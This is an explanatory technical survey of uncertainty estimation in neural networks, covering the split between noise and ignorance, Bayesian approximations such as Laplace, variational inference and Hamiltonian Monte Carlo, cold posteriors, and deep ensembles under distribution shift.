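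Two years later, Wizgall and colleagues (Mucsányi among them) tested methods on data for which they could calculate the true uncertainty of each kind. They kept the real inputs of 13 tabular datasets and generated the values to be predicted from a known random process. The true uncertainties of the two kinds had a correlation of 0.42, so a perfect method's estimates would also be correlated. An ensemble of neural networks gave a correlation of 0.36, and nearly all the other methods gave between 0.33 and 0.57, but one method based on decision trees gave 1.00.

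Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the problem is less severe than the 2024 results suggested, at least when epistemic uncertainty is defined as the spread of plausible explanations. Their models predicted quantities rather than classifying images, so the earlier ImageNet result still stands for classifiers. Two estimates can also be weakly correlated with each other and still be inaccurate. Across methods, the estimates' rank correlation with the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a stricter test from 2024, in which each estimate must change with its own kind of uncertainty but not with the other. Deep ensembles came closest, but no method fully passed.

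### Ignorance that more data does not cure

In 2017, Kendall and Gal defined epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data". Young proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) that this definition is inconsistent with the mutual information measure.

The proof uses a world with two regions. In region A, a separate coin flip decides each label. In region B, a single hidden coin flip decides whether every label is yes or every label is no. All the training data come from A, and the model has to predict a label in B. Anyone who knew the result of the hidden flip would know the label, so none of the uncertainty is aleatoric and the mutual information is 1 bit. No number of additional examples from A would reduce it, though a single example from B would reduce it to zero. The uncertainty is therefore entirely epistemic by the mutual information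 measure but not epistemic at all by Kendall and Gal's definition.

Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove. The San Francisco self-driving car's uncertainty about snow is also of the second kind. A few days of driving in a Boston winter would reduce it far more than another million miles in San Francisco. Developers can't tell from a single epistemic score which kind of data they need, and no calibration test on San Francisco data would reveal that the car lacks data on snow.

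Young argues that working systems take the definition literally when they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the same source, even if "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some data or other. This is a fair criticism of those systems, and it undermines the assumption that a larger dataset removes ignorance. But the basic distinction stands, because noise and ignorance are still clearly different in the two-region world.

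Young also shows that disagreement between models can nearly vanish while the ignorance remains. In a noisier version of the example, the hidden flip sets the chance of "yes" in B to either 90% or 10%, as in the third row of the table, so the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks in a setting where the best single forecast, averaged over both possibilities, is 50/50, and every network learned that forecast. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits by the end, when the ensemble's uncertainty seemed to come entirely from noise in the data.

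### Too few models

A small set of models can give a misleading split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, even if the models represent the remaining hypotheses faithfully. Researchers often use only five to ten networks because each one takes a lot of compute to train. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that a small set cannot produce some combinations of the two uncertainties.

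Suppose two models give "yes" an average probability of 99.5%. They disagree most if one gives 100% and the other 99%. The total uncertainty is then 0.045 bits, of which 0.040 is aleatoric and 0.005 epistemic. With 200 models, the same average could come from 199 that are certain of "yes" and one that is certain of "no", and all 0.045 bits would be epistemic. When a small set of models is nearly unanimous, the formula makes the aleatoric part larger than the epistemic part, whatever the real cause of the doubt.

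With $N$ models, this restriction applies only where aleatoric uncertainty is at most $1/N$ bits. Christensen and colleagues prove this exact boundary for questions with two possible answers and support it with simulations for questions with more. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so the restriction applies to more of their predictions. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with networks of 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest. Adding models to the ensemble raised the share. Christensen and colleagues think the restriction is only one cause of the decline in larger networks.

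They also found that aleatoric uncertainty was often better than epistemic uncertainty at detecting images from classes the networks had never seen, although epistemic uncertainty should be better suited to that task. Discarding aleatoric uncertainty as noise could therefore remove a useful sign that an input is unfamiliar.

### What to keep and what to replace

Kirchhof and colleagues do not want to abandon the two terms. They accept that separate estimates have been useful in structured tasks such as classification, where the inputs and outputs have a fixed form. They also see a role for these estimates in training, particularly in active learning, where a developer chooses which examples to pay people to label. A label that is mostly noise does little to improve the model, so the developer needs to distinguish noise in the data from the model's ignorance. They ask researchers to state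 how they define each estimate and what they intend to use it for.

Sale and others (2026), cited by Alamri and colleagues, defend the distinction more strongly, arguing that it is indispensable and that the faults lie in the current mathematics. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) offers some practical support. Its method trains separate parts of a network for the two estimates, using prediction error as the target for epistemic uncertainty and lasting ambiguity in the labels as the target for aleatoric uncertainty. This greatly reduced the correlation between the estimates on five benchmarks without hurting the predictions. The method needs data on ambiguity, such as several people's labels for each example, which few large datasets have.

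Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. They define epistemic uncertainty as how much the expected loss from a decision would fall after collecting further data by a stated method. This definition fits well with Young's result, because the researcher must specify which data to collect.

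Other proposals keep the distinction but change the formula. One averages the KL divergence between pairs of models drawn from the set, instead of comparing each model with the mean. For the pair at 90/10 and 70/30, this average is 0.097 bits, about twice the mutual information. Alamri and colleagues prove that the ratio is approximately two whenever the models are close. The average becomes infinite if one model assigns zero probability to an answer and another assigns it a positive probability.

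Another proposal, from *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), splits the variance for each possible answer $c$ separately:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y_c] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[p_\theta(c)\,(1 - p_\theta(c))\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\left[p_\theta(c)\right]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 if $c$ is the right answer and 0 otherwise. For the models at 90/10 and 10/90, the total of 0.25 splits into 0.09 and 0.16. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, adopt this version because it avoids the faults that Wimmer and colleagues found. This version fixes the problem with sliding ranges, since 30–70% and 45–85% now both score 0.013. It doesn't settle the dispute over the two certainties, which score 0.25 while complete ignorance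 scores 0.083. Both formulas measure disagreement, so neither would help with an ensemble like Young's, whose members have all learned the same forecast.

Grünefeld and colleagues also tried a fast approximation of the variance split on language models. The sum of the two parts had an AUROC of 0.63 for separating right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, where several answers can seem plausible, and close to 0.5 on TriviaQA's factual questions.

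For language models, Kirchhof and colleagues propose another category, underspecification, for cases where the user leaves out something the answer depends on. Someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out may not say in which country. The model may know every release date, and the dates aren't random, but it can't tell which one the user wants. This uncertainty is irreducible if the model has to answer at once, but reducible if it can ask the user first. They conclude that whether uncertainty in a conversation is aleatoric or epistemic depends on when the model stops asking questions.

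## Bayesian approximations

Splitting uncertainty into noise and ignorance takes a set of models that all remain plausible after training. Bayesian inference is a rule for how much each possible model should count. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the network's parameters (its weights) that the developer chooses before training. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$, the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the labels in the training data $D$:

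$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')\, d\theta'}$$

The result is the posterior. The prediction for a new input $x$ is the average over all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Training with log loss and weight decay amounts to searching for the peak of the posterior over the weights, under a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

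Neither integral has an exact solution for a neural network, because the output is a complicated function of the weights. Brute force is also impractical, since trying ten values for each weight of even a tiny network with 2,701 weights would mean running $10^{2701}$ networks. Researchers therefore either replace the posterior with a simpler distribution or draw samples from it.

### A posterior with one weight

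Suppose a program distinguishes "8" from "3" using one measurement $x$ of how round the left side of the digit is. It has one weight $w$ and gives "8" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-wx})$. The training data are ten images with $x = 1$, nine of them labelled "8". The prior for $w$ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10.

The Laplace approximation finds the peak of the posterior, measures how sharply the log posterior curves there, and fits a normal distribution with the same peak and curvature. Here the peak is at $w = 1.99$, where the program gives "8" a probability of 88% for the training images. The variance is one over the curvature. Each image contributes $p(1-p)$ to the curvature and the prior contributes one over its own variance:

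$$\frac{1}{10 \times 0.88 \times 0.12 + 1/10} \approx 0.87$$

The standard deviation is therefore 0.93, so $w$ could plausibly be 1 or 3. For another image with $x = 1$, the best weight gives 88% and the average over the posterior gives 85%. For an image with $x = 3$, much rounder than anything in training, the best weight gives 99.7% and the average gives 96.4%. Averaging raises the estimated chance of error for this image from about 0.3% to 3.6%, because multiplying $w$ by 3 also triples its standard deviation.

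With 1,000 training images at $x = 1$, 900 of them labelled "8", the standard deviation of $w$ shrinks to about 0.1, and both methods give a probability of more than 99.8% for "8" at $x = 3$, even though there is still no training image that round. The probability is this high because the formula assumes that the evidence for "8" grows in proportion to roundness. The posterior includes uncertainty about $w$ but not about whether that assumption is correct.

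### Simpler shapes for the posterior

For a whole network, the Laplace approximation follows the same steps after ordinary training. *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou et al., 2024) puts the extra computation at a few passes through the training data. The difficulty is the size of the curvature matrix, which has an entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Researchers simplify the matrix or use the last-layer form, which treats the earlier layers as fixed and computes a posterior only for the final layer. The last-layer form takes little computation but leaves out uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers extract. If those layers turn a squashed bug into the features of an "8", the prediction may show little uncertainty.

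The Laplace approximation typically errs because it fits a Gaussian around only one of the many peaks in a network's posterior. The Gaussian can also extend into regions where the true posterior is close to zero. Networks sampled from those regions predict badly, which makes the averaged prediction underconfident. A common remedy is to replace the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights.

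SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) fits a normal distribution to a network's weights, recorded at intervals near the end of training while the learning rate is high enough to keep them moving. It then samples networks from this distribution and averages their predictions. Training takes little more computation than usual. The distribution describes the region around a single solution, and the width of that region depends partly on the learning rate.

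Variational inference makes the approximation part of training. In Bayes by Backprop, every weight has its own normal distribution with an adjustable mean and spread. At each step, the software draws random weights from these distributions $q(\theta)$, computes the loss, and adjusts the means and spreads to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid \theta)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta)\right)$$

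The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second penalises distance from the prior. Maximising the whole expression brings $q$ as close to the posterior as its shape allows. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the method doubles the number of learnable parameters and slows training and prediction.

The main error in mean-field variational inference comes from treating the weights as independent. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights much better than their difference, giving the weights a correlation of −0.9 in a normal posterior. The best independent fit then gives the difference a tenth of its true variance, and so understates uncertainty most for the quantity that the data constrain least.

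Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest method to add to an existing system. Many developers already train with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on during prediction, runs the network several times on the same input and averages the results. It needs no further training, but every prediction requires several runs. The 2016 paper that introduced the method showed that it can be interpreted as a form of variational inference.

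With a fixed dropout rate, however, the spread doesn't necessarily shrink as training data is added. In the one-weight program, a rate of 10% would switch off the only input on one run in ten and give 50% on that run, whether there were ten training images or a thousand. A later version, concrete dropout, learns the rate from the data. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, tested it at Nvidia on networks that stand in for engineering simulations. On a car-aerodynamics dataset, concrete dropout, deep ensembles and a Gaussian-process method all generally gave higher uncertainty where their errors were larger. After rescaling on validation data, the predicted intervals also contained close to the intended share of true values on similar test data. An approximation can therefore be useful even if it doesn't match the posterior closely,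 especially if a developer can correct its scale afterwards.

### Sampling the posterior itself

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples networks from the posterior without assuming that it has a particular shape. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose valleys are the regions of high posterior probability. It gives the particle a random push, follows its motion in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for numerical error. The position after each round is one sampled network. The acceptance rule needs only the ratio of two posterior values, so the intractable denominator in Bayes' rule cancels out.

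In the long run, the samples follow the exact posterior. But each small step requires a pass through the whole training set, and nobody can be certain that a finite run has not missed an important region. Related methods such as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) require less computation because they use small batches of data and omit the accept-or-reject step, but omitting that step introduces a bias.

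Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used HMC to test how well methods that need less computation approximate the posterior. They ran it on 512 of Google's TPU chips, with a 20-layer network and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Three separate runs produced 720 sampled networks after a warm-up period, and each sample took 70,248 steps. In total, the runs made more than 60 million passes through the data. Separate runs gave similar predictions for most test images, although some weights differed.

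The table compares HMC with the methods that need less computation. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method's top answer matches HMC's. Total variation is the average amount of probability that would have to move between classes to turn the method's prediction into HMC's. For HMC, both figures compare one run with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
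|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Variational inference, independent weights | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

On uncorrupted images, the results favour the Bayesian approach. HMC was the most accurate, and only the single network was further from HMC than variational inference with independent weights. Deep ensembles came closer, which supports reading them as approximate Bayesian inference. SGLD was nearly as accurate as HMC, but its top prediction differed from HMC's on 8.5% of the images, so a good benchmark score does not show that a method has found the posterior. The image comparison did not include Laplace, SWAG or Monte Carlo dropout.

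### Failure on corrupted images

On images with added noise, blur and other corruptions (the last column of the table), HMC was slightly less accurate than one ordinary network and about 6 points less accurate than the deep ensemble. This is surprising because people most often recommend Bayesian methods for distribution shift.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain why Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can fail when the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. On heavily pixelated images, HMC was right 44% of the time and an ordinary network 69%, although HMC was more than 5 percentage points more accurate on clean images.

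The corner pixels of MNIST images illustrate the cause. They are black in every training image, so their value is zero and the weights attached to them have no effect on the training predictions. The posterior over those weights is therefore the same as the prior, and each sampled network has random values for them. When noise makes the corner pixels nonzero at test time, the network multiplies them by these random weights and passes the result to the next layer. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the unused weights to zero, so the trained network ignores the corners. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues show that the same problem occurs when some pixels are always a fixed combination of others.

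HMC's calculation was correct, since the data contain no information about those weights. The problem was the prior, which allows large random weights on inputs that never vary. A new prior that keeps these weights small improved the results. The finding still undermines the idea that a more exact posterior is safer, because SGLD and deep ensembles performed better here despite approximating the posterior less closely.

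### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) had raised a different doubt in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They sampled from the posterior raised to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is a temperature (unrelated to the one in temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores). A temperature of 1 gives the Bayesian posterior, and a lower one gives a narrower "cold" posterior. With $T = 1/10$, the data count as if every training image had appeared ten times. In the one-weight example, this cuts the standard deviation from 0.93 to 0.29 and raises the averaged prediction for the very round digit from 96.4% to 99.6%, close to the prediction from the single best weight.

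Wenzel and colleagues found that a Bayesian 20-layer network at $T = 1$ predicted worse on CIFAR-10 than a single conventionally trained network. Lowering the temperature below 1/10 greatly improved its predictions, and the benefit lasted down to 1/10,000. Its Brier score and ECE also improved. A film-review classifier did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. They also noted that many earlier papers had cooled their posteriors, sometimes by accident. Several papers on variational inference had done much the same by down-weighting the KL term.

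If the prior and likelihood describe the data correctly, counting the evidence more than once should make predictions worse. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data generated from the assumed model, where $T = 1$ gave the best predictions. For real data, they questioned the value of approximating a poor posterior more accurately.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image. When they switched augmentation off in Wenzel's code, the effect disappeared, and in their HMC experiments the film-review model did best at $T = 1$. One plausible explanation is that the altered copies carry extra information that the standard formula does not count, and cooling roughly makes up for it. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) complicates this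 account by reproducing the effect with augmentation alone, dataset curation alone or the prior alone. In *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to the effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the training data too loosely.

This dispute casts more doubt on the usual way of applying Bayes' rule than on the rule itself. The rule is correct given the right prior and likelihood, but developers routinely augment and curate their data in ways that the standard likelihood does not describe. Adjusting $T$ on held-out data is a sensible fix, but the quality of the uncertainty estimate then depends partly on those data, as it does with temperature scaling, and less on the Bayesian derivation.

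### The argument for Bayesian methods at scale

Papamarkou and 24 colleagues argue that large models make Bayesian methods more necessary. They gave Bing Chat the formula for sulfuric acid, written out as text, and asked whether the compound was called "osmium tetroxide". It answered yes with 100% confidence. They think a posterior would help a system flag such cases and pass them to a person. They suggest that estimates of epistemic uncertainty may be most valuable when large models handle material unlike their training data. They also think Bayesian methods could help with active learning and with adapting a large model to a task with little data, where a prior can add expert knowledge.

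The osmium example shows that chatbots badly need better confidence estimates. It is weaker evidence that Bayesian methods would provide them, since a posterior over weights might assign just as much confidence to a mistake that appears throughout the training data. Papamarkou and colleagues also concede that few researchers had tried Bayesian methods on language models by 2024, and that if such a method costs much more than ordinary training, it may be wiser to spend the money on a more accurate model.

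Critics of the approach also call its priors arbitrary. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) notes that individual weights have no interpretable effect, so nobody can state an informed belief about them. An engineer, by contrast, may know roughly how well a metal conducts heat. The usual reply is that the prior matters only through the functions it favours, and that the network's architecture largely determines those. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found some support for this when they tried three families of prior on the film-review model and its accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9%. But they tested it on data similar to the training data, and the black corners of MNIST show that an apparently harmless prior can matter a great deal once the inputs change.

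Misspecification, where none of the models under consideration is right, is harder to address. The one-weight program became almost certain about very round digits because every value of $w$ shared the same assumption. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest averaging over different model structures as well as different weights. This helps if someone has thought to include a structure that is roughly right.

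### What is feasible on large models

The objection that sampling takes too long has weakened. *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) reports that recent samplers take roughly as long as ordinary training, while older ones took 10 or 100 times as long. The recent samplers start from good solutions found by ordinary training and run several chains in parallel. In one experiment the paper cites, a sampler reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an 11-million-parameter network, compared with 90% for a deep ensemble.

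Sommer and Rügamer's largest example is Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The sampler covered 218 million of them during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text rose from 0.80 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.95 with the sampler, but the loss on English text worsened slightly, from 4.20 to 4.40. Sommer and Rügamer are advocates who chose their examples to make a case, but they agree that exploring the posterior fully and storing many sampled networks remain unsolved problems.

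Low-rank adapters reduce the problem further. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer freezes the original weights and trains corrections to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. A rank-8 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has only 65,536 trainable parameters, while the full matrix has nearly 17 million entries. Laplace-LoRA fine-tunes the adapter as usual and then fits a Laplace posterior to its weights. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) reports that this improves calibration and log loss in fine-tuned models, which are often overconfident. However, the posterior covers only what the model learned in fine-tuning and treats the billions of original weights as certain, including any that encode false facts.

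Extending the Laplace approximation to those original weights is difficult in practice because the curvature depends on the training data. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that developers rarely release this data, even for models they call open. Substitute data can be misleading. Grünefeld and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on newsgroup posts, then estimated the curvature from one group of topics at a time. Each estimate understated the uncertainty on the topics it came from. Assuming that every weight was equally uncertain gave a more accurate ranking of the test posts than any of these estimates.

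In October 2026, Edeling and Coveney published a method that finds the few directions in weight space along which a trained network's loss curves most sharply, without building the full curvature matrix. The method then fits a normal distribution along those directions, samples new weights from it and runs the network with each sample.

They found that the standard Bayesian formula worked poorly with so few directions. Its variance along them shrinks as the training set grows, which makes the intervals too narrow. They therefore divided the data term by the number of training records, so that the whole dataset counts as one average observation. In the one-weight example, with the prior unchanged, this would keep the standard deviation above 2 whether there were ten images or a thousand. The change has the opposite effect to a cold posterior, and it means that more evidence no longer narrows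 the posterior.

On a concrete-strength dataset, with a network of about a million weights, three directions were enough for 90% intervals to contain at least 90% of the held-out values. With the standard formula and 50 directions, the intervals contained only about 60%. Edeling and Coveney chose the number of directions using the same held-out values, so the 90% coverage is partly a result of that selection.

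The new scaling did worse on a small language model (1.6 million weights) that writes molecules as strings of characters. The unmodified model produced 8,692 valid molecules out of 10,000. Sampling its weights with the new scaling reduced this to 6,863 with one direction and 4,435 with three, while the standard formula left the output almost unchanged. Highfield (2026), a co-author of Coveney's, writes in his newsletter *How Science Works* that the method is a step forward but that nobody has yet shown it can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

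## Ensembles and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that a developer trains separately on the same data and whose predictions are then averaged. It needs no prior and almost no change to ordinary training code. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as an alternative to Bayesian networks. The method has five steps:

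1. Choose a network that outputs a predictive distribution, and train it with a proper scoring rule such as log loss.
2. Make several copies of the network (five by default) and give each copy different random starting weights.
3. Train every copy on the whole dataset, shuffling the examples differently each time.
4. Optionally, also train on slightly altered examples, moving each input by 1% of its range in the direction that raises the loss.
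5. For a new input, run all the networks and average their probabilities.

If the task is to predict a quantity, each network $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. With $M$ networks and an average prediction $\bar\mu$, the variance of the ensemble is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

Suppose five networks each predict a variance of 1. If their means are 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, the ensemble's variance is 1.4. If the means are 4, 8, 10, 13 and 15, the ensemble's variance is 15.8, although the average prediction is still 10.

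Older ensemble methods often gave each model a different random sample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made neural networks worse, because a sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Random starting weights and shuffling the data produced enough variety among the networks. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, and log loss fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and 0.79.

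### Why separately trained networks disagree

Training constrains a network only through the training examples. For example, the functions $x$ and $x^2$ both pass through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). Between those points they never differ by more than 0.25, but at $x = 3$ they differ by 6. A large network can represent many functions that fit its training data, and the random starting weights influence which one it learns. The networks in an ensemble therefore tend to agree near the training data but may disagree further away, where the data do not constrain their predictions.

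*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compares the functions that networks learn from different random starts. The networks reached similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their weights were almost uncorrelated and they made different mistakes. Copies saved at different points of a single training run were much more alike. Fort and colleagues then tested the networks on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. They measured disagreement with a divergence that is zero when all predictions match. The divergence was 0.384 for networks with independent starts, 0.153 for copies from a single run, and below 0.09 for samples from a normal distribution fitted around one trained network, as in SWAG.

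This helps explain why ensembles often do better than Bayesian approximations that explore only the region around one solution.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested ensembles on unfamiliar classes by training networks on MNIST digits and testing them on images of letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction on the letters rose much faster as they added networks than as they added Monte Carlo dropout samples. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Independent random initializations do not help when an unfamiliar input resembles a familiar one in the features that every network has learned.

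### Cheaper variants

An ensemble of five networks takes five times the computation and storage of one, so researchers have looked for ways to share the work:

- **BatchEnsemble** keeps one weight matrix per layer and gives each member two small vectors that rescale the layer's inputs and outputs, as *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) describes. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an extra member adds 2,000 parameters instead of a million.
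- **Snapshot ensembles** raise and lower the learning rate repeatedly during one training run and save a copy of the network in each cycle.
- **Last-layer ensembles** share the whole network except for several separate output layers, or heads.
- **Epinets** are small additional networks that estimate the epistemic uncertainty of a larger one.

Sharing parameters can remove the variety that makes an ensemble useful. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared four BatchEnsemble members on MNIST and found that they had nearly identical weights and almost never disagreed, whether the images were familiar, shifted or foreign. Snapshots have a similar weakness because they usually stay near one solution. Gillis and Trappenberg consider it an open question how different several heads can become when they all use the same features.

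### The 2019 test under distribution shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. It compares an ordinary network with six alternatives: temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, variational inference, and versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer.

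For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five levels of intensity, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the corruption became stronger, whichever method they used. The table shows the ECE across the corrupted versions. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the versions met or exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
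|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | not run | not run |
| Dropout, last layer only | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 13.5% | 27.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |

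The ensemble's advantage was largest under the most damaging corruption. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images and under mild corruption, but its ECE rose sharply under strong corruption because the temperature was fitted to clean data. Good calibration on ordinary test data therefore did not reliably predict good calibration after a shift. Ensembles of five networks achieved most of the improvement.

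Ovadia and colleagues also tested three kinds of data other than photographs:

- **Newsgroup posts.** They trained on ten topics and tested on ten others, as well as on unrelated sentences. Only the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about the new topics.
- **Online advertisements.** The model predicted clicks from 37 million examples, and the researchers created a shift by replacing category labels at random. The ensemble had the best Brier score until they replaced more than about 60% of the labels, when dropout overtook it. Temperature scaling made the Brier score worse than leaving the network alone.
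- **Bacterial DNA.** The model learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria, and the test data also included 60 classes it had never seen. Ensembles did best again, but fewer than 65% of the predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

The DNA result is the most sobering for safety, since a user who acted only on very confident predictions would still have been wrong more than a third of the time. The methods ranked differently on the handwritten digits of MNIST than on the other datasets. Variational inference was the least accurate method on normal digits but had the best Brier score by a wide margin on strongly rotated or shifted ones. It was also hard to train on larger problems, and Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on ImageNet, so success on a small benchmark like MNIST is weak evidence about larger systems.

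### What later tests changed

Later work has mostly confirmed that ensembles are a strong method, though their advantage is smaller than the 2019 figures suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg still describe ensembles as the standard against which researchers judge other methods. They also cite a 2020 study that found common metrics overstate the benefit of ensembles unless each method is recalibrated first, and a 2021 study in which the advantage shrank once the individual networks were well calibrated.

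Averaging the predictions of several networks tends to lower confidence, because the top probability of the average can never exceed the average of the members' top probabilities. It also tends to raise accuracy. Both changes improve calibration if the networks are overconfident, as the networks of 2017 were. If the networks are already calibrated, the same changes can make the ensemble underconfident. Many newer image models are well calibrated, so there is less room for ensembling to improve their calibration.

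Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods using equal amounts of compute, because training an ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much compute as training one.

### What disagreement measures

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) explains ensembles in frequentist terms rather than as approximate Bayesian inference. In frequentist statistics, uncertainty is how much a result would vary if someone repeated the whole procedure. Repeating the training of a network could give a different result because of a new random draw of training examples, or because of different starting weights and shuffling. A deep ensemble varies only the starting weights and shuffling.

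To separate variation due to the data from variation due to random training, Jain and Bates gave the training examples new random weights, which imitates drawing a new dataset, and trained an ensemble on each reweighted version. They did this for CIFAR-10, ImageNet, 900 images of skin lesions and a collection of news articles. The variation from new data was 21% to 55% as large as the variation from random training. Disagreement within an ordinary deep ensemble was 83% to 94% as large as the variation from random training, and ranking the test examples by either measure gave nearly the same order.

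Jain and Bates also proved that, with enough data and a correct model, the combined variation matches the Bayesian mutual information. For a yes/no question, this is approximately

$$\frac{V}{2p(1-p)}$$

in natural units (nats), where $p$ is the true probability of "yes" and $V$ is the variance of the model's prediction. A spread of 5 percentage points therefore counts about five times as much at 95% as at 50%. The proof assumes that some setting of the network's weights describes the data exactly and that the data determine those weights. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

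Their result explains why ensembles work without resampling the data. It also shows that neither new random starts nor reweighted data can add examples that nobody collected, such as snow for the San Francisco car. The networks may all have the same gaps in what they learned, as they did in Young's experiment. Jain and Bates suggest that a developer may reduce uncertainty more by training a larger ensemble than by collecting more data, but this applies only when the new data would be of the same kind as the old.

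### Whether one larger network would do

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested the common explanation that ensembles handle distribution shift well because their members disagree on unfamiliar data. It used the label-wise variance formula, summed over all possible answers, to split an ensemble's uncertainty into disagreement and the average uncertainty of a single network. For two networks that give "yes" 90% and 10%, the total is 0.50, with 0.32 from disagreement and 0.18 from the individual networks. Disagreement was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones, as expected, but the difference almost disappeared among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain. This held for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement rose under shift because each network had become less certain,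 so it added little information about whether an image was unfamiliar.

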